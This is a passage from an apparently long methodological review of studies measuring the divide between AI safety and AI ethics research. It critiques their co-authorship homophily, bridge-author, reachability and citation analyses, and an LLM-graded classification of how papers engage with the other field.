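| Homophily expected by chance | 51% | 52% |
| Assortativity coefficient | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Values as high as 0.66 are unusual outside groups with strong boundaries. Newman found 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco and 0.59 for the schedule of American college football, where teams play mostly within their own conference. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022) reports only 0.10 for gender among computer science co-authors in 2010.

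The comparison with gender slightly understates how much computer scientists co-author within their own gender. Karimi and Oliveira show that the coefficient shrinks towards zero when one group is much smaller than the other, even if people's preferences stay the same. Women were 21 percent of the computer science network, and a version of the coefficient that corrects for group size gives 0.14. This problem is minor in Roytburg and Miller's author network because its two sides have similar shares of the ties.

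A single coefficient can also hide differences between the groups. In an example from Karimi and Oliveira, the coefficient can be zero when a minority mostly seeks out its own members and the majority also mostly seeks out the minority. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) applied the measure to co-authors' universities, departments, positions and countries of origin, and noted that it doesn't show which components produce a pattern. The separate figures for safety and ethics help here, provided that each is compared with its own chance level.

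This correction matters most for safety papers, which tend to connect to each other even though more than half of the ties involving them lead to ethics papers. The share that stays within safety is 46.5 percent. It would be only 25 percent if ties ignored the fields, because ethics papers hold about 61 percent of the tie ends in that network. For ethics papers, the actual share is 61.6 percent and the expected share is 43 percent. Both literatures connect internally more than chance would predict, and safety is further above its chance level than ethics.

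The imbalance in tie ends is surprising because the corpus contains almost as many pure safety papers as pure ethics papers. If the homophily calculation used all of them, the average ethics paper has about one and a half times as many ties to other pure papers as the average safety paper. Ethics papers may have longer author lists, or more of their authors may publish repeatedly at the conferences in the corpus. Roytburg and Miller give no figures to distinguish between these explanations.

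### What the null models leave in

Roytburg and Miller tested homophily against both of their null models and report p-values far below 0.01. Shuffling the labels tests whether they matter at all, and rewiring the network tests whether the result could arise just because some authors have more co-authors than others. With two sides of similar size, both null models should give a homophily of about 50 percent on average, so the higher figure in the real network isn't surprising.

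Neither procedure deals with a problem with the author labels. A joint paper links its authors and also contributes to each author's label, so co-authors will tend to have matching labels even if nobody prefers to work within their own field.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and every author has three papers and takes the label of the majority. Two people who share one paper will have the same label 62.5 percent of the time, and those who share two will have the same label 75 percent of the time. Although the labels are random, tests against both null models would show significant homophily in a large enough network, because shuffling and rewiring each break the link between a paper and the labels of its authors.

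The real baseline depends on how many papers people have written and how many they share, which Roytburg and Miller don't report. If the baseline were 62.5 percent instead of 51, the coefficient for authors would fall from 0.66 to 0.55. At 75 percent, it would fall to 0.32, below the coefficient for papers.

A better test would shuffle the papers' labels, recompute each author's label from the shuffled labels, and then measure homophily. This would keep the built-in similarity between co-authors and remove only people's tendency to stay with one subject. Roytburg and Miller already have all the data needed to run it.

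The paper network doesn't have this problem. A paper's label comes from its title and abstract, and its ties come from its author list, so nothing forces two connected papers to have the same label. Two pure papers from different fields can share an author and both stay pure. Only 9.5 percent of papers are mixed, so leaving them out does much less damage than leaving out half of the authors. For these reasons, 71.2 percent, against about 52 expected by chance, is better evidence of a divide than the more visible 83.1 percent.

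### Why papers look less divided than authors

Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure for papers to a few bridging individuals. Someone who writes one paper with safety specialists and another with ethics specialists connects the two papers directly, even if the specialists never meet. In Roytburg and Miller's view, this small group connects the literature while the researchers remain segregated.

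The mechanism is right, and it is what happens to Ana's two papers in the example above. But it means that a tie between a safety paper and an ethics paper shows only that at least one person worked on both, not that a safety researcher collaborated with an ethics researcher. The author network either ignores such people or assigns them to one side, which partly or wholly hides their movement between the fields. Some of the difference between 83.1 and 71.2 percent therefore comes from how the two networks treat the same people. Another part probably comes from the built-in similarity of co-authors' labels.

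It is harder to tell from these figures whether only a few people work in both fields. In the paper network, someone with *k* papers creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ties. A researcher with ten pure papers in each field would create 190 ties, 100 of them between the fields. A hundred researchers with one pure paper in each field would also create a total of 100 ties between the fields. The homophily of 71.2 percent is therefore equally compatible with a few prolific people who work in both fields and with many who have each published once in the other field.

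The figures also don't distinguish collaboration across the fields from a change of career. Roytburg and Miller pool all papers from 2020 to 2025 into one network, and nearly half of those papers are from the last two years. A researcher who wrote about fairness until 2022 and about jailbreaking afterwards connects the two literatures in their data, even if she stopped working with her old colleagues when she moved.

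## Co-authorship: bridge authors and distance between the fields

Homophily covers only people who have written together. A safety researcher and an ethicist who have never met may still share a co-author or be linked by a chain of three or four people. Roytburg and Miller also studied these indirect connections and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few central authors and would collapse without them. Their figures support the claim of dependence, but most of that dependence is unrelated to safety and ethics. They didn't measure whether contact would collapse without the central authors.

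### How concentrated the bridges are

Roytburg and Miller calculate bridge concentration by finding the shortest path between each safety author and each ethics author, then measuring the share of these paths that pass through a small group of well-connected authors. For the main figures, they rank authors by degree, the number of co-authors each person has. The top 1 percent of the network's 4,564 authors is about 46 people, and the top 5 percent is about 228.

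| Share of cross-field paths through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Roytburg and Miller write that the 58.0 percent reveals a "hub-and-spoke" system in place of a broad dialogue. But when the field labels are shuffled, so that the two groups are arbitrary, 52.9 percent of the shortest paths between them still run through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. The real division into fields adds 5.1 percentage points for the top 1 percent and 1.7 points for the top 5 percent. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

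The 38.3 percent concentration in the rewired network is roughly what results from some people having many more co-authors than others. The real network's concentration is 19.7 points higher. Of those points, 14.6 remain when the labels are shuffled, so they must come from how researchers group themselves in general. For example, if a laboratory's junior members publish only with each other and with its director, all their paths to outside researchers go through the director.

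Even the last 5.1 points may partly result from how authors were labelled. If Roytburg and Miller used their pure labels for this test, every path between the fields must pass through a mixed author. Mixed authors tend to be more prolific, so this would push cross-field paths towards the top of the ranking even if nobody avoided the other field.

High figures are also easier to reach than they sound, because a path counts if anyone on it belongs to the top group. In *Collaboration in computer science*, Franceschet (2010) found an average distance of 6.4 steps between connected authors in a database of 688,642 computer scientists. A six-step path has five people between its ends. If each had an independent 35 percent chance of being in the top 5 percent, 88 percent of such paths would include at least one member of that group.

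The well-connected person on the path need not be the one who connects the fields, either. Suppose Finn, a doctoral student in AI safety, has written only with his supervisor and her other students. All his paths to ethicists start with the supervisor, so she counts as a bridge on all of them, even though the co-authorship that links the two fields may be three steps further along. A scientist's paths usually concentrate in this way. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, found that on average 64 percent of a scientist's shortest paths to other scientists run through a single collaborator.

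The abstract also misstates one of these figures. It attributes more than 85 percent of bridging connections to "just 5% of papers", but the calculation ranks authors, not papers. The mistake is in both the preprint and the version in the conference proceedings.

### A single field with the same dependence

Doctoral students who mapped AI safety's canon for LessWrong found that connections within AI safety depend heavily on a few people. Their network covers 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They ranked the authors by betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other people in the network run through a given author. Fewer than 10 percent of the authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60 percent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them had changed institutions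 in mid-career, often moving between universities and companies.

These percentages are compatible if most authors have a betweenness of exactly zero, because then far fewer than a quarter of them lie above the 75th percentile. If a full quarter of the 1,815 authors did, that would be about 454 people, and 60 percent of 454 is 272, which is more than the 181 who make up 10 percent of all the authors. Most authors probably do have a betweenness of zero. Someone with one paper in the corpus is tied only to that paper's co-authors, who are all tied to each other, so no shortest path needs to go through that person.

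But bridging and having several affiliations both require at least two papers, so people with several affiliations would be overrepresented among the bridges even if changing jobs did nothing for their networks. Comparing them only with others who have at least two papers would remove this effect. Several readers also pointed out that the corpus is small. One estimated that adding the output of fellowship programmes and similar organisations would more than double it, and the students agreed that a larger corpus would be a useful check.

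For the same map, the students also calculated an assortativity coefficient of 0.087 for institutions, apparently by type, which means that universities, companies and nonprofits work together almost as often as they would by chance. (Roytburg and Miller's percentages imply a coefficient of 0.66 for safety and ethics authors.) So a network can depend on a few busy people for its connections even when it is hardly divided. Reliance on a few bridge authors is therefore weak evidence of a split, and the case for one has to rest on other measures.

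### What happens when the busiest authors leave

Roytburg and Miller removed the authors with the most ties, 50 at a time, and recalculated the shares. They report that connectivity fell at a rate that "far outpaces the decay in our null models" and that after 100 removals the paths through the top 1 percent "vanish entirely".

Those paths vanish because the people in the top 1 percent have gone. The group has about 46 members, and Roytburg and Miller had removed 100 authors. They almost certainly kept the original group throughout, since a newly chosen top 1 percent would have had at least some paths running through it. The share is zero in both null models as well, and it would be zero in any network treated this way. (After 50 removals it was still 13.2 percent, so a few members must have survived the first round. Either the group was a little larger than 46, or the ranking that defined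 it differed from the one used for removal.)

A share of zero also doesn't mean that the fields have lost touch. Once a group of authors is removed, its share of the cross-field paths is zero whether or not other paths remain. Other paths did remain in this case, and after the same 100 removals, 81.8 percent of them ran through the surviving members of the top 5 percent.

The share for the top 5 percent is also the better place to compare the rates of decay.

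| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Over 200 removals, the share fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired ties. It fell slowest in the real network, which is the opposite of what Roytburg and Miller wrote.

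The only results that favor their claim are those for the top 1 percent after the first 50 removals. That share fell by 45 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 35 with rewired ties. But it started higher in the real network, where it fell by 77 percent of its starting value, compared with 73 percent with shuffled labels and 91 percent with rewired ties. By this measure, the rewired network still decayed faster. The 13.2 percent that remained in the real network was not significantly above its null value.

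The table does support one version of the fragility claim. After the removal of 200 authors, as few as 28 members of the top 5 percent may have remained, and half of the surviving paths still ran through them. In the rewired network, the paths had spread out much more. The real network seems to have few alternative routes, so paths keep shifting to the next busiest authors. But this is true of the whole author network, because the figure for shuffled labels is almost the same. AI safety researchers would presumably have similar trouble reaching each other.

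Roytburg and Miller do not report how many cross-field pairs still have a path between them after each round of removals. Finding out whether contact would collapse would require comparing that count with the same count for pairs inside each field.

Recalculating homophily without the best-connected authors gives better evidence that they matter to the links between the fields. Overall homophily rose from 83.1 percent to 89.7 percent after 200 authors were removed and to 90.7 percent after 400. With 400 removed, the cross-field share of ties had fallen from about one in six to about one in eleven, so the best-connected authors evidently have more than their share of ties to the other field.

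Some of that rise comes from the way a shared paper counts toward both co-authors' labels, which makes the labels more alike, especially for people with few papers. If each paper's field were assigned by coin toss, two authors who share one paper would match 62.5 percent of the time if each had three papers, but 54 percent of the time if each had nine. Removing the most prolific authors would therefore raise homophily somewhat even if nobody preferred co-authors from their own field.

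In the equivalent test on the paper network, the share of ties that stay within safety rose from 46.5 to 62.0 percent after 400 removals, while the share for ethics fell from 61.6 to 56.7 percent. Roytburg and Miller infer that safety's links to other work are concentrated in a few "hub" papers, but their percentages suggest a simpler cause. The ethics side's share of all tie ends fell from 61 to 46 percent, which can only happen if the removed papers were disproportionately ethics papers. With fewer ethics papers left, safety papers would connect to each other more often even if ties formed without regard to field. In that case, the share within safety would have risen from about 25 to about 37 percent, which accounts for 12 of the 15.5 points.

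### How far apart the fields are

Reachability is the share of author pairs connected by a path of a given length or less. The next table gives Roytburg and Miller's results for the author network. The last column is a rough benchmark calculated from those results.

| Steps | Within safety | Within ethics | Between fields | √(safety × ethics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
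| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | 34.4% |

A safety author is more likely than an ethicist to reach a random ethicist within five co-authorship steps. This is possible despite the gap between the fields because reachability depends on how well connected both people are, as well as on any boundary between them.

Suppose 60 percent of safety authors and 40 percent of ethics authors belong to one large connected network with no boundary between the fields, and everyone else is isolated. A path then connects two authors only if both belong to the network, which is true of 36 percent of safety pairs (0.6 × 0.6), 16 percent of ethics pairs (0.4 × 0.4) and 24 percent of cross-field pairs (0.6 × 0.4). Cross-field pairs are connected more often than ethics pairs because each includes a safety author, who is more likely to belong to the network. The low figure for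 ethics means that ethics authors are more scattered, perhaps in small teams that rarely publish with one another at these conferences.

In this example, the cross-field figure is the square root of the product of the other two, and the benchmark in the table is calculated the same way. The benchmark is crude, since real networks don't divide neatly into connected and isolated people, but it allows for the difference between the fields. Cross-field reachability is 41 percent below the benchmark at three steps, 10 percent below at five and 2 percent below at seven. This suggests a boundary between the fields at close range, among co-authors of co-authors, that has almost disappeared by the seventh step.

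Roytburg and Miller compared the cross-field figure with the plain average of the two within-field figures. They found gaps of 1.4 points at three steps, 2.4 at five and 1.0 at seven, and the last was not statistically significant. If they used pure labels, some of the gap at three steps is also automatic, because two pure authors from different fields cannot be one step apart.

In the text, they also emphasise that 16.9 percent of cross-field pairs are within five steps, far below the 21.5 percent they say would be expected if the labels were shuffled. That baseline is hard to reconcile with the table. Shuffling makes all kinds of pairs equally reachable on average, so the baseline should equal the share of all pairs of labelled authors that are within five steps. For 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, that share is 18.6 percent. It could reach 21.5 percent only if about five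 in six of the labelled authors were on the safety side.

The most likely explanation is that the shuffle also labeled mixed authors, whom the real calculation left out. Mixed authors have more papers than average and are probably easier to reach, so including them would raise the baseline. The 4.6-point gap would then partly reflect the difference between mixed and pure authors. The gap is 1.7 points against a baseline of 18.6 percent.

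Roytburg and Miller also compared weighted path lengths and found that cross-field paths are longer than those within either field, although they call the averages "superficially similar". The only figure they give is a weighted distance of 6.0, which is enough to connect 80 percent of safety pairs. Connecting the same share of cross-field pairs takes a longer distance, which they don't state. The longer cross-field paths are consistent with the reachability of ethics authors, because the average distance covers only connected pairs, while an ethics pair with no path between them still lowers reachability.

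All of these distances are probably too long, because the network includes only papers that passed the filter for safety or ethics. If a safety researcher and an ethicist wrote a paper together about machine translation, it doesn't count as a tie. Two studies of computer science as a whole show how much missing papers can matter. Newman used about 13,000 papers and found an average distance of 9.7 steps, with 57 percent of authors in the largest connected group. Franceschet used 1.2 million papers and found 6.4 steps and 85 percent. His data also cover many more years, which gives people more time to become connected, but he considers the earlier collection unrepresentative because of its limited coverage. Missing papers lengthen paths within each field as well as between them. They distort the comparison most if people from different fields tend to work together on subjects that belong to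 neither.

### How the figures were repeated

A later newsletter essay, *Closing the Gap* by bradleclerc, presents the removal test as showing total disconnection. It says that without the top 1 percent of bridge authors, connectivity between the two communities "drops to zero", meaning that they are completely disconnected. In the test, the share of paths through authors already removed from the network fell to zero. This happened after 100 removals, about twice as many people as the top 1 percent contains.

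Roytburg and Miller made this mistake easy by writing, right after the zero, that "overall connectivity plummets" without giving a figure for overall connectivity. bradleclerc also repeats the abstract's slip about 5 percent of papers, and quotes the 58 and 88.1 percent without their null values. The essay does give a baseline for reachability, but it is the doubtful 21.5 percent. In Roytburg and Miller's data, half of the authors with two or more papers have used the vocabulary of both fields, yet the essay says that a researcher who tries to do both kinds of work basically doesn't exist.

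In the preprint's abstract, Roytburg and Miller wrote that removing a small number of authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation". They cut that sentence from the abstract of the proceedings version, but in the main text they still claim that the real network decays faster than the null models.

Academic papers have so far been more careful. Silva and Oduro cite the study for who is separated from whom and for the concerns the two fields share. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which reports interviews with experts, cites it for the existence of a divide and omits the bridge figures. In its interviews, people describe not knowing whom to approach, an obstacle that path length can't measure. One participant had trouble finding a way in to researchers who study how people use AI. Another had attended IASEAI, the conference meant to bring the fields together, and thought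 its attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year".

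## Citations and direct engagement with the other field

Citations can reveal contact that a co-authorship network misses, so an obvious test of how separate the fields are would be to count how often each cites the other. No published study appears to have done this. Roytburg and Miller analyzed co-authorship, and Silva and Oduro worked from titles and abstracts, which don't include references.

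The closest evidence comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who used a language model to check the full text of each paper for whether it refers to the other field. The model classified 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers as never doing so.

### Three ways to link papers by citation

Direct citation links a paper to each work it cites. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same work, and *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (2019) defines the strength of this link as the number of references the two papers share. Co-citation links two papers that later papers cite together, and its strength is the number of later papers that cite both.

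Suppose an ethics paper on hiring software and a safety paper on reward hacking come out in the same month. Neither cites the other, so they have no direct link. If they share four references, their coupling strength is 4 and will never change. If ten later papers cite both, their co-citation strength is 10 and may keep growing.

Both indirect measures could make the fields look closer than they are. If a policy paper opens by warning that AI may discriminate and may escape control, and cites one source for each claim, it creates a co-citation link between two researchers who may never have heard of each other. Coupling can mislead because nearly everyone who studies chatbots cites the same few technical reports. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* by dividing the weight of each shared reference by the number of times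 their whole dataset cites it. A report cited 500 times then adds only 1/500 to the link between two papers, while an article that only those two papers cite adds 1/2.

Direct citation is the most relevant measure, and the only one that can show whether ethics cites safety more than safety cites ethics. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) also favors it for grouping papers by subject, on the grounds that indirect links are probably less accurate. But direct links are scarce. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) reports about 600 million of them in one large database, compared with roughly 30 billion co-citation links and 100 billion coupling links. It suggests that coupling may work better for small and medium collections, and a few thousand papers on ethics and safety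 would be a small collection.

Co-citation would be the worst choice here because much of the safety literature is very new, and co-citation leaves out papers that nobody has cited yet (*A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping*, 2023).

### How many cross-citations to expect

A large field attracts more citations than a small one even if researchers have no preference for their own side. A count of cross-citations therefore needs a baseline, and the simplest one comes from the sizes of the fields:

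expected cross-citations = *R* × *N*(other field) / (*N*(ethics) + *N*(safety))

Here *N* is a field's number of papers and *R* is the number of references that the citing field makes to papers in either field. References to anything else don't count. In an invented example with 300 ethics papers and 100 safety papers, the calculation looks like this:

| Citing field | References to either field | To the other field | Expected | Actual / expected |
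| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 250 | 0.4 |
| Safety | 400 | 120 (30%) | 300 | 0.4 |

AI safety and AI ethics researchers each cite the other field at 40 percent of the rate expected from its size. The raw percentage of citations that go to the other field is three times as high for safety researchers as for ethicists, but this is because the fields differ in size.

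The expected number of citations between the fields depends on who sorts the papers. Roytburg and Miller count about as many ethics papers as safety papers, while Silva and Oduro count almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. If 30 percent of the references in safety papers went to ethics papers, that would be 59 percent of the expected number by the first count and 46 percent by the second.

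Timing matters even more, because authors can't cite papers that don't exist yet. Silva and Oduro's percentages imply about 35 safety papers from 2020 and about 1,290 from 2025, which is 59 percent of their six-year total. Someone writing about fairness in 2022 could have cited very few of the safety papers in that corpus. A baseline that used the total sizes of the fields would make ethicists of that period seem to ignore work that didn't exist yet. A fair baseline would treat each year separately and include only papers that had already appeared.

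Citations between research fields can be measured. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a large publication database to trace how AI research and other fields have cited each other since 1950. They found that early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science.

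### Maps of one field at a time

Several groups have used citations to map safety alone, ethics alone, or trustworthy AI as a whole. Their maps show the problems a citation study of the divide would face.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* draws on CSET's Map of Science, which at the time grouped publications by citation links. CSET's analysts found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 percent matched a list of safety keywords. After reading titles and then samples of abstracts, they kept eight clusters, containing 15,197 papers in total: three on robustness, two on interpretability and three on reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of having it specified in advance.

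They also found a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI in general. Its most-cited works include two books about the distant future, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as well as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that gave safety its engineering agenda. That agenda included robustness, but the large cluster on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) was separate.

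By this evidence, safety is itself several literatures. If few citations between ethics and safety proved that the two are separate fields, the same reasoning would divide safety into separate fields too. Part of this fragmentation comes from the scale of the map. It divided more than 1.9 million papers into nearly 2,000 AI clusters of about 950 papers each, so any field of 15,000 papers will be split across many clusters. A study of the divide would need to compare citations between ethics and safety with citations between areas within safety, such as robustness and reward learning.

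*Exploring Clusters* can't supply the ethics half of that comparison, because CSET's keywords included "transparency" but nothing on fairness. A later CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust*, covered both sides. It identified 18 clusters relevant to trustworthy AI, on topics including adversarial attacks, algorithmic fairness and differential privacy. The words "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" appeared across AI research, while "privacy" and "transparency" were concentrated in fewer clusters. This finding shows where the words are used, but not how often fairness researchers cite work on adversarial attacks.

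ETO's map of AI safety would be misleading for this purpose. The prominent safety clusters it lists include algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as data poisoning, so a citation from one fairness paper to another could count as a citation within safety. The clusters also now combine citation links with text similarity, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the current Map of Science, so two groups of papers that regularly cite each other could end up in different clusters because they use different words.

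Jehn and colleagues mapped research on global catastrophic and existential risk, which overlaps with the older, more philosophical part of AI safety. They used bibliographic coupling on 3,437 documents and found ten relevant clusters, one of them on AI. Every cluster shared some references with every other, and the AI cluster overlapped strongly with the field's founding texts. They did not look for AI ethics. Their procedure would also need to change to study separation, because they removed documents that shared no references with the main group. They checked the removed documents by hand for important work, but in a study of two fields, such documents could be the strongest evidence of a split.

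On the ethics side, Laufer and colleagues drew a citation network of FAccT papers, and *Whose fairness?* (2026) compares the citations that papers on AI bias receive from within its corpus with their total citations. A citation from outside the corpus could come from a safety paper, but it could just as well come from a law review or a hospital study.

### Grading how a paper treats the other field

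Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to grade how papers treat the other field. They gave it 3,536 papers, all but 19 of their dataset. For each paper, they told the model which corpus it came from and asked for two scores from 1 to 4.

| Score | Engagement | Integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Never addresses the other field | Stays within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
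| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics or methods from both without connecting the fields' concerns |
| 3 | Discusses its positions, or the tension between the fields, as a major thread | Argues that the fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes its positions, or the relationship between the fields, the central topic | Builds a joint framework, method or proposal |

The scales have four points because a model might otherwise default to the middle value when uncertain. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores define the four engagement modes. The table divides the papers in each mode by field.

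| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |

Disengagement covers 95.4 percent of all papers. The other 163 consist of 72 in coexistence, 59 in bridging and 32 in confrontation.

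Some of the mode names don't match the scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe radical confrontation as an active effort to discredit the other side, but a paper is classified this way if it discusses the other field's positions at length, even politely, without bringing the fields together. They describe compartmentalized coexistence as acknowledging the other side only rhetorically, but papers in this mode score 3 on integration, which requires arguing that the two fields' concerns are connected. These 72 papers may do more to join the fields than their label suggests. Together with the bridging papers, they total 131, or 3.7 percent of the corpus.

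Safety papers refer to the other field more often than ethics papers do (about 40 percent against 25 percent), but mostly in passing. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely to confront the other field. One such argument is that fears of losing control over AI assume that AI systems work, when deployed ones often don't. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.9 percent of safety papers confront it, while bridging is about equally common, at 4.8 percent in ethics and 5.4 percent in safety.

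Safety papers may refer to ethics more often than the reverse because there are more ethics papers to refer to, rather than because safety researchers are more curious about the other field. The ratio of 40 to 25 is 1.6, and Silva and Oduro count 1.9 ethics papers for every safety paper, so the fields' sizes could account for the whole difference. By Roytburg and Miller's count, they would account for none of it. The model may also count a short closing statement on ethical considerations as a reference.

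The higher rates of coexistence and bridging in safety may partly come from sorting papers by origin. If a Google paper on discrimination entered the safety corpus, the model would treat it as a safety paper with an unusual focus on ethics.

### How far to trust the labels

To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh graded 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and a random 100 from disengagement. Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for engagement, which is moderate agreement, and 0.38 for integration, just below moderate. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62.

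This procedure could hardly have lowered agreement, since only the human scores changed, and they moved towards the model's. Some of the changes were probably real corrections, because the model had to support its scores with quotations where it could, and a person grading 272 papers will miss things. But only the earlier pair of kappas measures independent agreement, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the check "independent human verification" when they discuss their study's limits.

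The modes may still be right despite low kappas for the scores, because only differences across the line between 2 and 3 can change a paper's mode. If a person scores a paper 1 and the model scores it 2, for example, both scores are low and the mode is unaffected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't report agreement on the modes, which would be more useful than agreement on the scores.

The check of disengaged papers covered only 100 labels. Even if all of them had been correct, up to 3 percent of the other labels in that mode could be wrong at 95 percent confidence. The model first labeled about 3,360 papers as disengaged, so roughly 100 engaged papers could be missing from the results. Adding them would lower disengagement only slightly, from 95.4 to about 93 percent. But it would matter a great deal for the rarer modes, which together contain only 163 papers, and it could change the comparison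 between the fields.

The 75 and 60 percent figures come from a yes-or-no label for whether a paper refers to the other field or its literature, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report no check of that label. The label is also inconsistent in at least one small way. If all 26 ethics papers in radical confrontation referred to safety, they would make up about 6 percent of the ethics papers that do so. The published figure of 5.5 percent implies that the model recorded no reference to safety in about two of the 26, though a paper can hardly confront a field without mentioning it.

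### What "disengaged" covers

In their theoretical discussion, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields. The scores show only that a paper doesn't discuss the other field's positions or combine the two fields' concerns. There are many possible reasons for this other than refusal, and the scores can't distinguish between them.

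The safety corpus includes papers on training methods and image generation, where there was no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. A paper can also draw heavily on the other field and still count as disengaged. Under the prompt, an ethics paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped develop, gets an engagement score of 1 unless it addresses safety researchers' positions or the relationship between the fields. This applies even if the paper adopts methods from the safety literature and cites it throughout.

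About 21 percent of all ethics papers and 34 percent of all safety papers refer to the other field but are still disengaged from it. So more than a third of the disengaged safety papers show at least some awareness of ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see practical reasons to avoid the debate, such as keeping a project on course or protecting its funding from political fights.

The main weakness of the 95.4 percent figure is that it has no baseline. Few papers in any field make another field's positions a major thread. Even within safety as defined here, a study of label noise in random forests probably doesn't engage with the literature on superintelligence. If Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ran the same prompt on interpretability and reward learning, or on AI ethics and human-computer interaction, they might well find disengagement above 90 percent too. Without such a comparison, the figure is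 good evidence that explicit debate between ethics and safety is rare in research papers, but weak evidence that the two fields avoid each other.

### Where engaged papers meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of the engaged and disengaged papers, using the risks and remedies one of them had assigned to each paper. The sharpest contrast is between work on values and work on robustness.

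| Remedy | Bridging | Confrontation | Disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normative and moral reasoning | 30.5% | 31.3% | 9.9% |
| Reward modelling and learning | 25.4% | 37.5% | 10.1% |
| Robustness and adversarial resilience | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |

The fields engage with each other most directly over value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question. For example, they might use a reward model, which predicts what people will approve of, and examine whose approval it should predict. Confrontation papers criticize the same step, for instance by questioning whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target. Coexistence papers discuss these two subjects about as often as disengaged papers do.

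None of the 59 bridging papers addresses adversarial robustness, although about 12 would if they covered it at the same rate as the disengaged papers. The gap is too large to be chance, but the scoring rules probably caused part of it. Under the prompt's rules, a paper that combines a fairness metric with a robustness technique integrates the fields only if it treats each as a concern of its own field and connects them. Showing that poor robustness leads to discrimination isn't enough either. Yet these are the papers one would expect to join ethics and safety on this subject. The engaged group does include at least one technical result, a proof that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone.

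A similar pattern appears with fairness. Depending on the mode of engagement, 42 to 50 percent of engaged papers mention discrimination as a risk, compared with 35 percent of disengaged papers. But only 18 to 25 percent of engaged papers include methods for measuring or reducing unfairness, compared with 30 percent of disengaged papers. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but they are in the same direction as the results for robustness. People who write about both fields mostly discuss values and governance, while engineers mostly write for their own field.

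Critics of the other field seem to know its subject matter. In ethics confrontation papers, 30 percent of the risks and remedies come from the list that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up for safety, compared with 39 percent in bridging papers and 17 percent in disengaged ones. The equivalent figures for safety papers are 57, 61 and 28 percent.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, sort the arguments in the 163 engaged papers into 15 themes, but did not check this coding against independent human judgements. The most common theme, found in about three quarters of the engaged papers from each field, is that claims about safety need better evidence. One ethics paper argues that many benchmarks never define what they measure. One safety paper finds that tools meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may be detecting the word "not" instead. Both papers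 question the validity of tests, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider a joint account of what tests can establish the largest opportunity for bridging the fields.

No theme was significantly more common in one field than in the other, but with so few papers, only large differences would be detectable. Some narrower comparisons suggest that the fields have different priorities. For example, public oversight of AI comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics.

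The model also labelled whether each paper endorsed, qualified, contested or only described the risks and remedies it discussed. Of its 1,254 labels, only 17 (1.4 percent) were "contests". Even if all 17 came from the 32 confrontation papers, that would be about one for every two papers. Either the model underused the label, or most of the papers under "radical confrontation" accept the risks and remedies they discuss, sometimes with reservations. The second explanation is plausible because the scoring rules can place a paper in that mode even if it isn't hostile.

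## Where each literature is published

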